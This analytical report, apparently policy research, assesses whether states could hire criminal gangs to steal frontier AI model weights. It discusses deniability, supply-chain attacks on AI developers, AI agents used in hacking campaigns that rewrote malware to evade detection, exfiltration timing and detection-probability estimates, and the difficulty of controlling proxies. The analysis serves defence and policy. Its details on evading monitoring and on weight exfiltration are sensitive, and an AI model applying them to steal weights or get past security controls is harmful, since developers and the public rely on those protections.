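The best reply to Canfil is that a denial can work even if nobody believes it. The cadets wanted milder retaliation against Iran even though most thought its ties to the insurgents were strong. Sukin and Hedgecock also cite research by Abramson and Baram, who found that states choose milder, face-saving responses to cyberattacks even when they are highly confident who was responsible. A government that wants to avoid a confrontation can use the gang's involvement as a reason to do so, and the pretence may therefore suit both sides.

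States also keep using proxies. Participants at a Chatham House workshop in November 2025 said that proxies were "no longer marginal or exceptional actors". This is only weak evidence against Canfil, because states may be using proxies for their manpower or speed. Russia, the main example, is also fighting a war in which it has already suffered many of the diplomatic consequences that deniability would help it avoid.

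Canfil's argument is most convincing when the state has to equip and direct the theft from start to finish. It is much weaker if the gang already has a way into the developer's network, or if the state gets involved only after the theft, because the state has then given the gang little help that could be traced back to it.

### Why weights are harder to disown

Unlike stolen logins and card numbers, which almost any criminal can use, the weights of a frontier model are useful only to someone with the hardware to run them. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that researchers at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had recorded no attack involving Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight Chinese model, and believe it is too expensive for hackers to run. If hackers can't afford to run a model they can download for free, few gangs would steal a larger one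 for their own use. They could still demand a ransom for it or sell it, but the buyers who could make full use of it are mostly governments and AI companies, so an investigator who has ruled out extortion has few suspects left.

China would be high on that list whatever the intrusion looked like. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* reports that researchers have seen Chinese groups target proprietary AI research and models. In the example above, an investigator who initially put the probability of state involvement at 50 percent, instead of 10 percent, would still put it at 24 percent after the criminal markings and at 74 percent after the quiet month. A gang might give another government better cover than it would give China, because fewer people would suspect that government.

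A criminal group also can't hide the state's use of the weights after the theft. If the developer recognises its model in use, perhaps by the model's response to a secret passphrase, it knows who has a copy regardless of who broke in. The state could claim, perhaps truthfully, that it bought the files from strangers. It could also avoid being detected this way by running the model only on closed machines, but it would have to give up any use that lets outsiders send the model questions.

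The state would have even more deniability if the criminal group published the weights online, because once thousands of people had downloaded them, having a copy would not prove that the state was involved in the theft. But the state's rivals would have the model too, so the state would lose any advantage it had hoped to gain from being the only one to steal it.

### AI agents instead of gangs

A newer argument is that states no longer need human proxies for deniability, because AI agents (programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions) can do the hacking. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than those using models from Anthropic or OpenAI, because the Chinese companies don't report criminal misuse of their products. He describes an operation in July 2026 in which up to eight agents spent four days on Taiwanese government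 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that analysed the attack, couldn't tell which model the agents used.

AI agents could also remove some of the clues that investigators rely on. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* describes a Russian-linked spying campaign in which agents kept rewriting malware until security systems stopped detecting it. Code that changes this often is harder to match with a group's earlier work. Using an agent instead of a hired hacker also means there is one less person who could be arrested or decide to testify.

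So far, though, the people directing agents have left plenty of traces. In October 2026 a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used agents to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike still linked the campaign to China, and it recovered transcripts in which the operator stepped in at decision points and instructed the agents in Chinese. People were still directing the work in the Russian-linked campaign, too.

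Agents also make mistakes of their own. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a man whose agent misconfigured a file server and exposed his whole operation, including his tools and session logs, to researchers at Palo Alto Networks. None of the agent's autonomous attacks had succeeded. These cases can't show how often agents expose their operators, because an operation that left no trace wouldn't be among them.

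Even an agent that left no trace would protect a state differently than a gang would. It might make the attacker harder to identify, but if investigators succeeded, the state would have nobody else to blame. A gang has its own motives and a criminal record, so a government can plausibly say that the gang acted alone. The cadets' milder response to Iran depended on having insurgents to punish instead. A state could combine the two by having a gang run the agents, but it would again rely on people whom investigators can find and arrest.

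## What access criminals already have to AI companies

A gang gives a state better cover if it already has access to the developer's network. Some gangs do get into AI companies' networks, often by stealing logins from thousands of organisations at once and working out afterwards which logins are worth using.

### Footholds in bulk

Many stolen logins come from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from an infected computer. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that some infostealers now also look for the settings files of AI coding assistants. These files may hold unencrypted API keys, the long passwords that programs use to identify themselves to each other. An infected programmer's laptop can give a thief access to the employer's systems as well as the programmer's own accounts.

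The thieves use some of these logins and sell others. Average prices for stolen accounts with AI services more than doubled in 2026, according to Mitchell. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, describes sellers offering access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at up to 97 percent off. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. Buyers can use a model but don't get its weights. However, thieves also use the same methods to steal logins to company networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal server that sorted and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets in real time. A thief could use such a tool to pick out the few secrets that belong to an AI developer.

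Poisoned software packages reach even more companies. Programmers build on free packages from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), and many companies' systems fetch new versions automatically. An attacker who takes over a package's publishing account can add code that runs wherever somebody installs the next version. That code is most useful to the attacker on build systems, which assemble a company's software and often hold credentials for its servers.

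Thefts on this scale have become common. In November 2026, an attacker with stolen logins for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, pushed password-stealing code into tens of thousands of projects. The code ran in more than 1,800 of them (Help Net Security, *Week in review*, 2026). *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a separate campaign whose victims included Harvard University and the Japanese investment firm SoftBank.

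### TeamPCP and LiteLLM

TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780, ran the campaign that came closest to frontier developers. In late March 2026 the group claimed responsibility for planting malware in several popular programming tools, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). These included Trivy, which companies use to check their software for security flaws, and LiteLLM, which connects applications to models from many AI companies. The malware stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens (which work like passwords) from the build systems it reached.

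Programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*), so the malicious code could spread widely in the hours before somebody found and removed it. A later audit led by the security company Mandiant found only two compromised versions.

*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Wiz into what TeamPCP did with stolen keys. The group used a free tool to test which keys still worked. Within 24 hours of confirming a key, it was listing the victim's databases, file storage and running programs. A company that took a few days to replace its keys would have been too late to prevent this.

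Google Threat Intelligence Group found that TeamPCP made money from the stolen logins through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that TeamPCP sells logins for AI tools to other criminals. A state that wanted a foothold could also have bought logins from TeamPCP.

### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a security breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM.

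Most claims about the size of the theft come from Lapsus$, an extortion group that claimed to have taken about four terabytes. Hartman reports the group's breakdown as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. These samples suggest the group probably had some real data, but they can't confirm the total, and an extortion group has good reason to exaggerate.

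Other unconfirmed reports suggested that the thieves had obtained customers' datasets and information about those customers' secret AI projects. This would matter most to a state, but it has the least evidence behind it. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the claims.

It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got in. Hartman cites a report that the group used a stolen login for Mercor's VPN, the private connection staff use to reach the company's network. Researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, so one group may have passed the access to the other. Nobody has shown that this happened at Mercor.

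### TanStack and OpenAI

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages connected with TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, and the malware reached OpenAI directly. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the malware infected two employees' devices and got into some internal code repositories those employees could use. According to OpenAI, the attackers took a limited number of credentials and no other information or code. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which let a user's computer verify that an app comes from the company. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached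 customer data or its own production systems or intellectual property, or had used the stolen credentials to get back in.

This is OpenAI's own account of its breach, although it brought in an outside forensics firm. Its statement that no other code left the repositories is stronger than its statement that it found no evidence of wider damage, because the second depends on whether its logs would have shown any. The account is still credible, partly because the malware was built to collect credentials and partly because OpenAI admitted some embarrassing details. For example, it was already introducing settings that would have blocked the package, but the two devices didn't have them yet.

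Attackers also returned to LiteLLM in October 2026. They used a leaked master key, which nobody had revoked, to steal GitHub tokens and publish another malicious version, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). A stolen key works until someone revokes it, and even a company that has recently dealt with a serious breach can miss one.

### Models held for ransom

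Criminals have also stolen AI models, though no one has shown that they have stolen one from a frontier developer. Google's report on the second quarter of 2026 describes several extortion cases in which attackers took proprietary models, source code and prompts. The victims were technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). One group stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless the organisation paid. Mitchell reports that attackers also took source code, prompts, model scripts and passwords from a company that makes AI tools for generating media.

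Mandiant, which Google owns, investigated these cases, so they are better evidence than a gang's boasts. Outsiders can't check the details, though, because Google hasn't named the victims. The cases show that extortion groups will take a model when they find one and expect its owner to pay.

They are much weaker evidence of whether such groups could steal a frontier model. A healthcare company's model is probably far smaller, and the company may well store it alongside its other research files. Even a gang that had found a frontier model would still face the problem of moving it out unnoticed.

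### How far this is from the weights

The table lists the places where an intruder might arrive, and the best public evidence that one has.

| Place | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| A supplier to frontier developers | Mercor confirmed a breach, but the claimed four terabytes are unconfirmed |
| A frontier developer's employee devices | OpenAI confirmed two infected devices |
| A frontier developer's code repositories | OpenAI confirmed access to some of them and the theft of a few credentials |
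| Employees' accounts with online services | Security researchers, not criminals, reached accounts belonging to OpenAI staff |
| Models at other kinds of company | Google reported thefts from victims it didn't name |
| Storage holding a frontier model's weights | No publicly confirmed break-in |

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three researchers from a company called Hacktron got into OpenAI staff accounts, hoping OpenAI would reward them for finding flaws. In late July 2026, they used Claude Opus 4.8 to find a weakness in the outside software behind OpenAI's user forum, but couldn't get the attack to work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and the next day they used it to get into some forum users' ChatGPT accounts, including some that OpenAI employees had connected to internal email. The job took less than three days, and one of the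 men estimated that it would have taken him two or three months without Claude. A criminal gang could presumably have done the same.

None of these routes automatically gives access to the weights. A code repository normally holds the instructions for training and running a model, while the weights are in separate storage with its own access list. A thief who stole a login from an engineer not on that list would still have to find a flaw or steal a second login from someone with more access. RAND's experts rated capable criminal groups very highly at widening access in this way, but they were considering an average technology company.

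Suppose that 50 of a developer's 3,000 employees can copy the weights, and that malware infects k employees' devices at random. The chance that it reaches at least one of the 50 is:

P = 1 − (1 − 50/3,000)^k

With two infected devices, as at OpenAI, the chance is about 3 percent. With 20, perhaps spread over several campaigns, it is about 29 percent. The staffing figures are invented, and infections aren't really random. Engineers install more packages than lawyers and are more likely to work with the weights, which raises the chance. But a developer could lower it almost to zero by requiring the 50 to use separate machines that can't install outside software. A thief who infected the right person's device would still have to get past any further checks, such as a rule that a second employee must approve large copies.

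Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May that frontier models were "highly resilient to direct compromise" and that the software connecting them to other systems was weaker. The passage is mainly about attacks on AI systems in use, so it is only weak evidence that developers guard their stored weights well. Google also develops frontier models and has an interest in their being seen as secure.

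### What a state could do with less

Access that doesn't extend to the weights could still be valuable, especially to a state that wants a developer's training methods. The Hacktron researchers could have read the affected employees' ChatGPT conversations, which may have included research plans.

The training data in Mercor's files would reveal which abilities the developers who ordered it are trying to improve. If Lapsus$'s account is accurate, the files also contain passports and recorded interviews, which an intelligence service could use to impersonate specialists or decide whom to approach. App certificates would let a state disguise malware as OpenAI's software. However, OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used them, and it blocked Apple's approval of new Mac apps signed with them.

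A foothold could also be the first step in a state's own operation. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes a probably China-linked operator who used AI agents to attack at least 19 organisations. The agent that attacked a supplier of semiconductor equipment started with the company's VPN addresses and several shared passwords. It isn't clear who had gathered these beforehand, or how.

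North Korea may have benefited more directly from TeamPCP's thefts. At the end of March 2026, attackers poisoned axios, another widely used JavaScript package. Google's analysts attributed the attack to a suspected North Korean group, and Hartman reports that nobody had established how the group got the token it needed to publish the package. TeamPCP's malware collects tokens of this kind, and the timing fits. If the token came from TeamPCP, a state-linked group was using access that criminals had stolen. But the group could also have stolen the token itself, in which case the attack would show that a state doesn't need criminals to poison a popular package.

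Access that criminals sell widely has some drawbacks for a state. Hartman mentions that stolen credentials were distributed to about 300,000 users of BreachForums, a criminal forum. When so many people could have used a login, investigators have little idea who did, but any of those people might use it clumsily and alert the victim. A state that needed months inside a developer's network would want a login that nobody else had. It would have to pay more for the login, or take it, before the gang offered it elsewhere.

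Criminals' advantage in finding footholds may also be shrinking. The operator who attacked the 19 organisations got in or extracted data at ten of them, often after giving AI agents little more than a web address and a one-line goal. The agents mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and old software flaws, which should be less common at a frontier developer. But a state that can search for weaknesses this easily has less reason to pay a gang for an ordinary way in, and more reason to save its money for access that its own AI agents can't find.

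## Whether ransomware groups could take weights without being noticed

An extortion group that had broken into a developer's network would still have to find the weights and copy them out before anyone stopped it. A state would usually also want the developer never to find out about the theft. These groups have plenty of practice at copying data in bulk, but much less at keeping a theft secret afterwards.

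### Speed and patience

The extortion group CL0P has run five campaigns on the same plan, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). It buys a zero-day in file-transfer or storage software that many companies use, breaks into as many of them as it can before anyone notices, copies as much data as possible, and then demands money from each victim. The group needs to stay unnoticed until it has copied the data, but it reveals the theft when it demands payment.

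A state that wants a model's weights would normally prefer that the theft never be discovered. Once the developer knows, it can block the route the thieves used and strengthen its defences. It may also release a newer model sooner, and its government may retaliate.

In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) describes a similar split in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. Criminals worked for immediate impact, while espionage groups tried to stay in the network as long as possible. The table compares the two, using Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) and examples from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models.

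| | Extortion groups | Espionage groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time | In one case, hours from first access to bulk theft | A median of 122 days before discovery |
| Tools | Ransomware, stolen logins, the victim's own administrative software | Light malware on network devices that security software can't monitor, the victim's own administrative software |
| Volume taken | As much as possible, in one case over a terabyte | Often chosen files or mailboxes, though one Russian-linked group took hundreds of gigabytes |
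| Behaviour after entry | Head for databases, destroy backups, lock out staff, demand payment | Blend in with administrators, erase logs, keep a way back in |

Criminals and spies differ more in their behaviour than in their tools. Mandiant found that both use legitimate software to avoid detection, so some ransomware groups know how to go unnoticed. They attract attention mostly because they make money by extorting their victims.

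Criminals' division of labour also makes a theft easier to notice. In 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed its access to another, up from 4 percent in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Over the same period, the median time between entry and hand-off fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. A state could hardly buy access that quickly, so it would need an arrangement with the first group beforehand. The first group breaks into many companies at once, and security firms are likely to recognise its malware.

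### What the dwell times show

The median time between an intruder's entry and discovery was 14 days across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases. SecurityWeek reports that the median in 2015 was 146 days. Espionage took longer to discover in 2025, with a median of 122 days, and cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden way into network equipment, averaged 393 days.

Ransomware gangs often end their own dwell time by announcing themselves to the victim, so their dwell time of a couple of weeks, compared with a few months for spies, does not show how quickly victims catch them. In 44 percent of the ransomware cases, the victim first heard about the intrusion from the attackers. In 41 percent the victim found the evidence itself, and in 15 percent an outsider told it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen*, reports that nearly half of victims lose data before they detect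 the intrusion.

In CL0P's most recent campaign, attackers were exploiting a flaw in Oracle's business software by August 2025, and the extortion emails arrived in September. The group seems to have stayed hidden until it was ready to ask for money. Ransomware victims most often learn of a breach from the attackers' demand, which they would not receive from a group that never asked for money.

A quiet gang would still have to avoid detection by the victim's own staff and by outsiders such as security companies. The 41 percent figure doesn't measure how often staff would notice such a gang, because some staff probably noticed only when ransomware started locking their files. Mandiant's figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, including those by the quietest criminals and spies.

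Even after discovering an intrusion, the victim may not be able to tell what the intruders took. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs, so in the median espionage case, the records of the first month are gone by the time the victim starts looking. A developer in that position might know that someone had been in its network for four months but not whether they had copied the weights.

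### Moving a terabyte

A model's size depends on its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. If it has N parameters stored in b bytes each, and the thief can move r bytes a second, copying takes:

t = N × b / r

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A connection of 100 megabits a second carries 12.5 megabytes a second, so copying the model over it would take about 22 hours. At one megabyte a second, it would take about 12 days.

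The table compares this with some criminal thefts. Criminals have offered to sell about five gigabytes of data that they said came from the French developer Mistral. A Russian-speaking criminal took the 26 gigabytes from a victim and, according to Anthropic, hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for them.

| Data | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At one megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
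| Data offered as Mistral's | 5 GB | 7 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| Data offered for $1.5–2.5 million | 26 GB | 35 minutes | 7 hours |
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 22 hours | 12 days |
| One trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 TB | 44 hours | 23 days |
| Claimed Mercor theft | 4 TB | 3.7 days | 46 days |

The Mistral files totalled five gigabytes, about one two-hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter model, so they can't have included the full weights of a model that size. The table also shows that some data worth a lot to criminals takes only minutes to copy. A gang used to such thefts would have to stay connected for much longer to take a frontier model.

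At the slower speed, an intruder with the overall median of 14 days would just have time for one copy of the one-terabyte model, while one with the espionage median could make ten. But the thief also has to find the weights and get permission to read them, which may take longer than the copying. Suppose that the chance of discovery is the same every day and that half of all intruders are caught within m days. The chance of remaining undetected for t days is then:

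P = 2^(−t/m)

| Time the thief needs | If half are caught within 14 days | If half are caught within 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| 22 hours of copying | 96% | 99% |
| 12 days of copying | 55% | 93% |
| 60 days of searching and 12 of copying | 3% | 66% |

The 60 days are invented, and the medians come from many kinds of company rather than frontier developers. The calculation also treats a day of heavy copying as no riskier than a day of quietly looking around. Still, it suggests that an intruder of average stealth could copy the weights unnoticed if the job were quick, but would almost certainly be noticed before finishing a two-month job. A gang would therefore have its best chance if it started close to the weights.

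A large company might not notice a terabyte in its total traffic, but the servers that store weights should send very little data outside, so a developer that limits or monitors their outgoing data is more likely to catch the thief. However, Mandiant has investigated cases in which attackers copied out entire virtual disks despite software meant to stop data from leaving. Research on compressing weights may also weaken defences that rely on noticing large transfers.

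### Large thefts without ransomware

In February 2022 Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data from the chipmaker Nvidia. The company confirmed that an intruder had taken employee logins and some proprietary information, and said it had found no evidence of ransomware. Lapsus$ published some of the files and demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove a limit on how fast certain graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency.

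Nvidia didn't confirm the amount. If the claim was accurate, the criminal group Lapsus$ took about as much data from Nvidia as a one-trillion-parameter model contains. But the theft didn't stay secret. Nvidia knew about the intrusion before the end of the month, and the group wanted publicity.

Anthropic describes a more recent theft of similar size, in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, another extortion group, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They put the data on a public website to press the company to pay. Other affiliates went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. This theft and the Nvidia case are good evidence that criminals can steal this much data. They are weaker evidence that criminals could steal frontier weights, which a developer should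 guard more closely than a company guards its customer records.

Thefts like these grew from around 2 percent of financially motivated cases in 2020 to more than 15 percent in 2025, according to a Google analyst quoted by CyberScoop, who was counting incidents that involved only data theft and extortion. Gangs that work this way never lock the victim's files, which is the step a victim is most likely to notice. To keep the victim from learning of the theft, they would only have to skip the ransom demand as well.

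Ransomware groups would want another source of income in return. Coveware estimates that nearly a quarter of victims paid in CL0P's first campaign of this kind, in 2021, but it considers such campaigns less effective now. Google expects that falling profits may lead some ransomware groups to try other ways of making money. Selling weights to a private buyer would be one way to do that.

### When one copy is enough

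How much secrecy a state needs after the theft depends on what it wants the weights for. A state that only wants to run the model could tolerate discovery a week after the weights were copied, if it would risk retaliation. The stolen model would lose its lead within months anyway.

Discovery of the theft would do more harm to a state that wanted to search the model for weaknesses, because the developer could then replace the model or add filters, and customers might stop relying on it.

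Secrecy matters most to a state that hopes to steal later models too. In the units used earlier, a released model stolen on its first day is worth 8 to a state that can use it at once. If the state could steal three models in a year, four months apart and each with the same lead, it would collect 24. If the developer noticed the first theft and locked the gang out, the state would lose the other 16.

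A gang that is likely to be noticed is a poor choice for a government that wants lasting access to a developer's systems. It seems better suited to a single theft of an exceptional model, such as an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. But the developer probably guards that model more closely than any other, and a state that expected only one chance would want its most capable team to make the attempt. A gang might still be the better choice if it had already reached the weights, since the opportunity could disappear before the state's own team took over.

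### Whether AI tools close the skill gap

Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individual attackers. One of its examples is a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude in spring 2026 to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular tool for building websites, and break into at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform for managing political campaigns. In a ShinyHunters case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

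These attackers became faster and could reach more targets, but they didn't necessarily get better at hiding. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed his own server's address and the login details for several of his tools. He also sold stolen payment cards from a website whose address imitated that of the French national police. Anthropic adds that such operators often don't understand the networks they are in and leave the details to the AI. Some state hackers do use AI to avoid detection, as the Russian-linked campaign did by constantly rewriting its malware, and a gang could presumably do the same.

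The criminal with the 26 gigabytes later turned to AI companies. After stealing keys from an AI vendor's testing environment, he attacked about 30 companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. Anthropic found that he tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and that all of them failed. This is Anthropic's account of its own defences, and he wanted to use the model rather than take its weights. Still, the case shows that criminals already want unreleased models. Some of them also care little about being noticed, since any of the 30 companies could have warned the others.

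The three Hacktron researchers who used Claude to get into OpenAI staff accounts then reached OpenAI's private code environment on GitHub through one of those accounts, and proved it by submitting a proposed change to the code, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*. The researchers said they didn't read or download the private source code, and there is no evidence that they reached any weights. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. One of them told CBS News that the hack might take less than a day with newer models.

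However, the researchers' team had previously hacked Apple, Google and Microsoft Teams, among others, so the case is much better evidence that AI helps experts work faster than that it turns ordinary criminals into experts. The researchers also stopped and reported what they had found, so it is unclear how much further they could have gone before OpenAI noticed.

Working faster could help a gang even if its members never learned to hide. If AI cut the 60 days of searching in the earlier example to 6, the whole job would take 18 days. The chance of finishing undetected would rise from 3 to 41 percent for an intruder who faced the 14-day median, and from 66 to 90 percent for one who faced the espionage median. The gang would gain far more than the spies, because spies can already work slowly with less risk of being caught.

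That scenario is optimistic for the gang. Agents that try everything at once are likely to set off more alarms each day, which would shorten the 14 days. Defenders also have AI tools. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work after the Hugging Face breach. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and he blames the vast majority of successful intrusions on human and systemic failures. Most of Anthropic's cases are from 2026, so his assessment may already be out of date. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to what the average gang can do.

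## Whether a state could control the thieves

A gang that steals a model's weights for a state can also keep a copy. Political scientists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives a task to an agent that has its own aims and knows more about the work. An ordinary employer faces the same problem but can check references, inspect the workplace and sue. A state that hires thieves to hide its role in the theft gives up most of these safeguards.

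States delegate dangerous work to outside groups. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) reports that 134 of 285 rebel groups active since 1945 had an explicit or widely accepted link with a foreign patron. The patrons avoided casualties and much of the expense of a war, but lost some control over it. Much of the theory about hired hackers borrows from research on groups like these, and only some of it applies to theft.

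### Choosing a gang

A state can't tell how skilled or loyal a gang is before hiring it. Salehyan calls the resulting risk of picking a bad agent adverse selection. Sponsors of rebels have tried to reduce this risk by choosing ethnic kin, whom they find easier to understand, or by requiring long training, which deters the insincere. Some send an adviser to assess the rebels. Cuba sent Che Guevara to the Congo in the 1960s to help Laurent Kabila start a rebellion, but Guevara advised against supporting him.

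A state could test a gang's skill with a small job, but a gang that behaves well when little is at stake may not do so once it holds a frontier model's weights. The gang's reputation is also an unreliable guide, because the people now using a well-known name may not be the ones who earned the reputation. Chatham House describes Russian groups that splinter, merge and take new names, sometimes because of internal disagreements.

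A state that hires the lowest bidder may well hire a gang that plans to cheat by selling a second copy of the weights. Suppose the theft would cost any gang $5 million. A gang that would sell only to the state has to charge at least that much, but one that expects to sell a second copy for $20 million could charge the state nothing and still make $15 million.

### Watching the work

Once it has the job, a gang can put in less effort than it promised or do things the state never wanted, which Salehyan calls agency slack. A gang that took the money and barely tried could report that the developer's defences were too strong, and the state would struggle to prove otherwise. The state can solve this by paying only for results, because it can test the delivered files by running the model. But a gang that isn't paid if it fails will ask for a higher fee, or give up early and make money from whatever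 customer records it found on the way.

Salehyan distinguishes two kinds of monitoring. In "police patrols" the sponsor watches the agent directly, for example by placing advisers in a rebel unit. In "fire alarms" it relies on others to complain, as civilians and aid organisations do when rebels abuse people. An intelligence officer could sit in on the gang's planning, though a captured adviser can expose the sponsor. Fire alarms are nearly useless for a secret theft, because the developer is the party most likely to complain and the plan depends on it not knowing.

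Monitoring also produces records. A state might ask for screenshots from inside the network or lists of the files found there, which would be strong evidence if police seized the gang's computers. Other covert groups have had this problem. *The Management of Terrorist Organizations* describes how French police captured a large cache of documents from the Basque separatist group ETA at a chair factory in 1986.

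RANE, a risk analysis company, argued in October 2024 that guiding and monitoring criminals closely enough to prevent accidents would defeat the purpose of using them. It added that contractors often hire subcontractors, who may hire others, and that an instruction can change as it passes down the chain. Each middleman can also keep part of the money, so that the people doing the work receive less than the state thinks it is paying them.

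### What the gang wants

A state wants the theft to stay secret and usually wants the only copy, while the gang wants to be paid soon and, if possible, more than once. Once inside a rich company's network, the gang will also see other ways to make money, such as demanding a ransom, that would expose the operation. Canfil expects proxies to pursue their own agendas when the state gives them too little incentive.

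Paying a gang more is less effective at controlling it if the gang has other customers. Salehyan gives the example of UNITA, an Angolan rebel group that received support from the United States, South Africa and other African countries and so depended less on any one of them. A gang with several government clients could play them off against each other. It could also sell the same weights to each of them, because weights can be copied.

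### Skill against obedience

Better information wouldn't solve all of this. According to *Competence versus control*, an article on governing through intermediaries, the more fundamental problem is that capable intermediaries have power over whoever employs them, because they can help or harm their employer. Tight control reduces the danger but also limits what the intermediaries can do.

A gang that could break into a frontier developer would have plenty of leverage over the state. It could earn a good living without the state, it would know how to hide, and other governments would want to hire it. A weaker gang would be easier to frighten, but it would probably fail without a lot of help from the state.

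Sponsors of rebels sometimes keep control by giving a group enough resources to survive but not enough to win, so that it still needs its patron. A group that wins can turn on its sponsor. Rwanda armed Kabila's rebellion in the Congo, and after taking power Kabila expelled his Rwandan advisers and armed insurgents fighting Rwanda. But a state that wants weights can't ration its help like this. A rebellion weakens the enemy even if it never wins, whereas a gang that gets only halfway to the storage servers delivers nothing. If the gang succeeds, it has the files before its sponsor does.

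### What carries over from sponsored violence

Borghard and Lonergan (2016) apply this reasoning to hackers in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?*, which describes two dilemmas for the sponsor. In the first, which they call Promethean, a state gives its proxies tools that the proxies could turn against it. In the second, a state empowers proxies whose political agendas are broader or less restrained than its own, and the proxies exceed their mandate and set off a crisis.

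The Promethean dilemma applies well to model theft. A gang that receives an unknown software flaw or custom malware for one theft can use it again on anyone, including companies in the sponsor's own country. William Akoto writes in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Cyber Wars* that proxies can help a state hide its true capabilities from its adversaries, but lending them its best tools would undo that benefit. The stolen model creates a similar risk. Few gangs could run it, but a gang could sell it to the sponsor's rivals.

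The escalation dilemma needs more changes to fit extortion groups. Canfil mentions hackers who are more nationalistic than their government's policy, but an extortion group has little political motivation and is more likely to cause escalation through greed or carelessness. If the gang locked the developer's systems for ransom after stealing the weights, espionage would become a disruptive attack on a large company, and the victim's government might respond more harshly.

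RANE points to the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline by DarkSide, a suspected Russian criminal group. The attackers seem to have thought they were hitting only the company's office systems, but the attack caused days of fuel shortages in the southeastern United States, and the group apologised. The precedent is limited, since RANE itself calls the case an outlier and DarkSide apparently wasn't working to a state's orders, but it shows that skilled criminals can badly misjudge the effects of their actions.

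Byman and Kreps (2010), in *Agents of Destruction?*, analyse state-sponsored terrorism in the same terms, covering why states delegate to terrorist groups, how they try to control them, and what strains the relationship. Their cases are Iran's sponsorship of Hizballah, Syria's of various Palestinian groups and the Taliban's of al-Qaeda. Al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001 brought an American-led invasion that drove the Taliban from power.

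Berkowitz's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Dangerous Delegation*, builds on Byman and Kreps and summarises the benefits they see for states that sponsor terrorist groups. The groups work in secret, which gives the sponsor deniability, and they let a militarily weak state make credible threats. Only deniability has much to do with theft, because a state that steals weights isn't trying to frighten anyone. The risks Berkowitz lists are more relevant to theft, as sponsored groups have switched targets, publicly failed at important operations and even attacked their sponsors.

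Some evidence is more favorable to sponsors. Berkowitz cites research that found sponsored terrorist groups were more likely than unsponsored ones to negotiate with their targets and killed fewer people on average. Sponsors may restrain their groups or pick groups that are already restrained, and either would count as some success at managing an agent.

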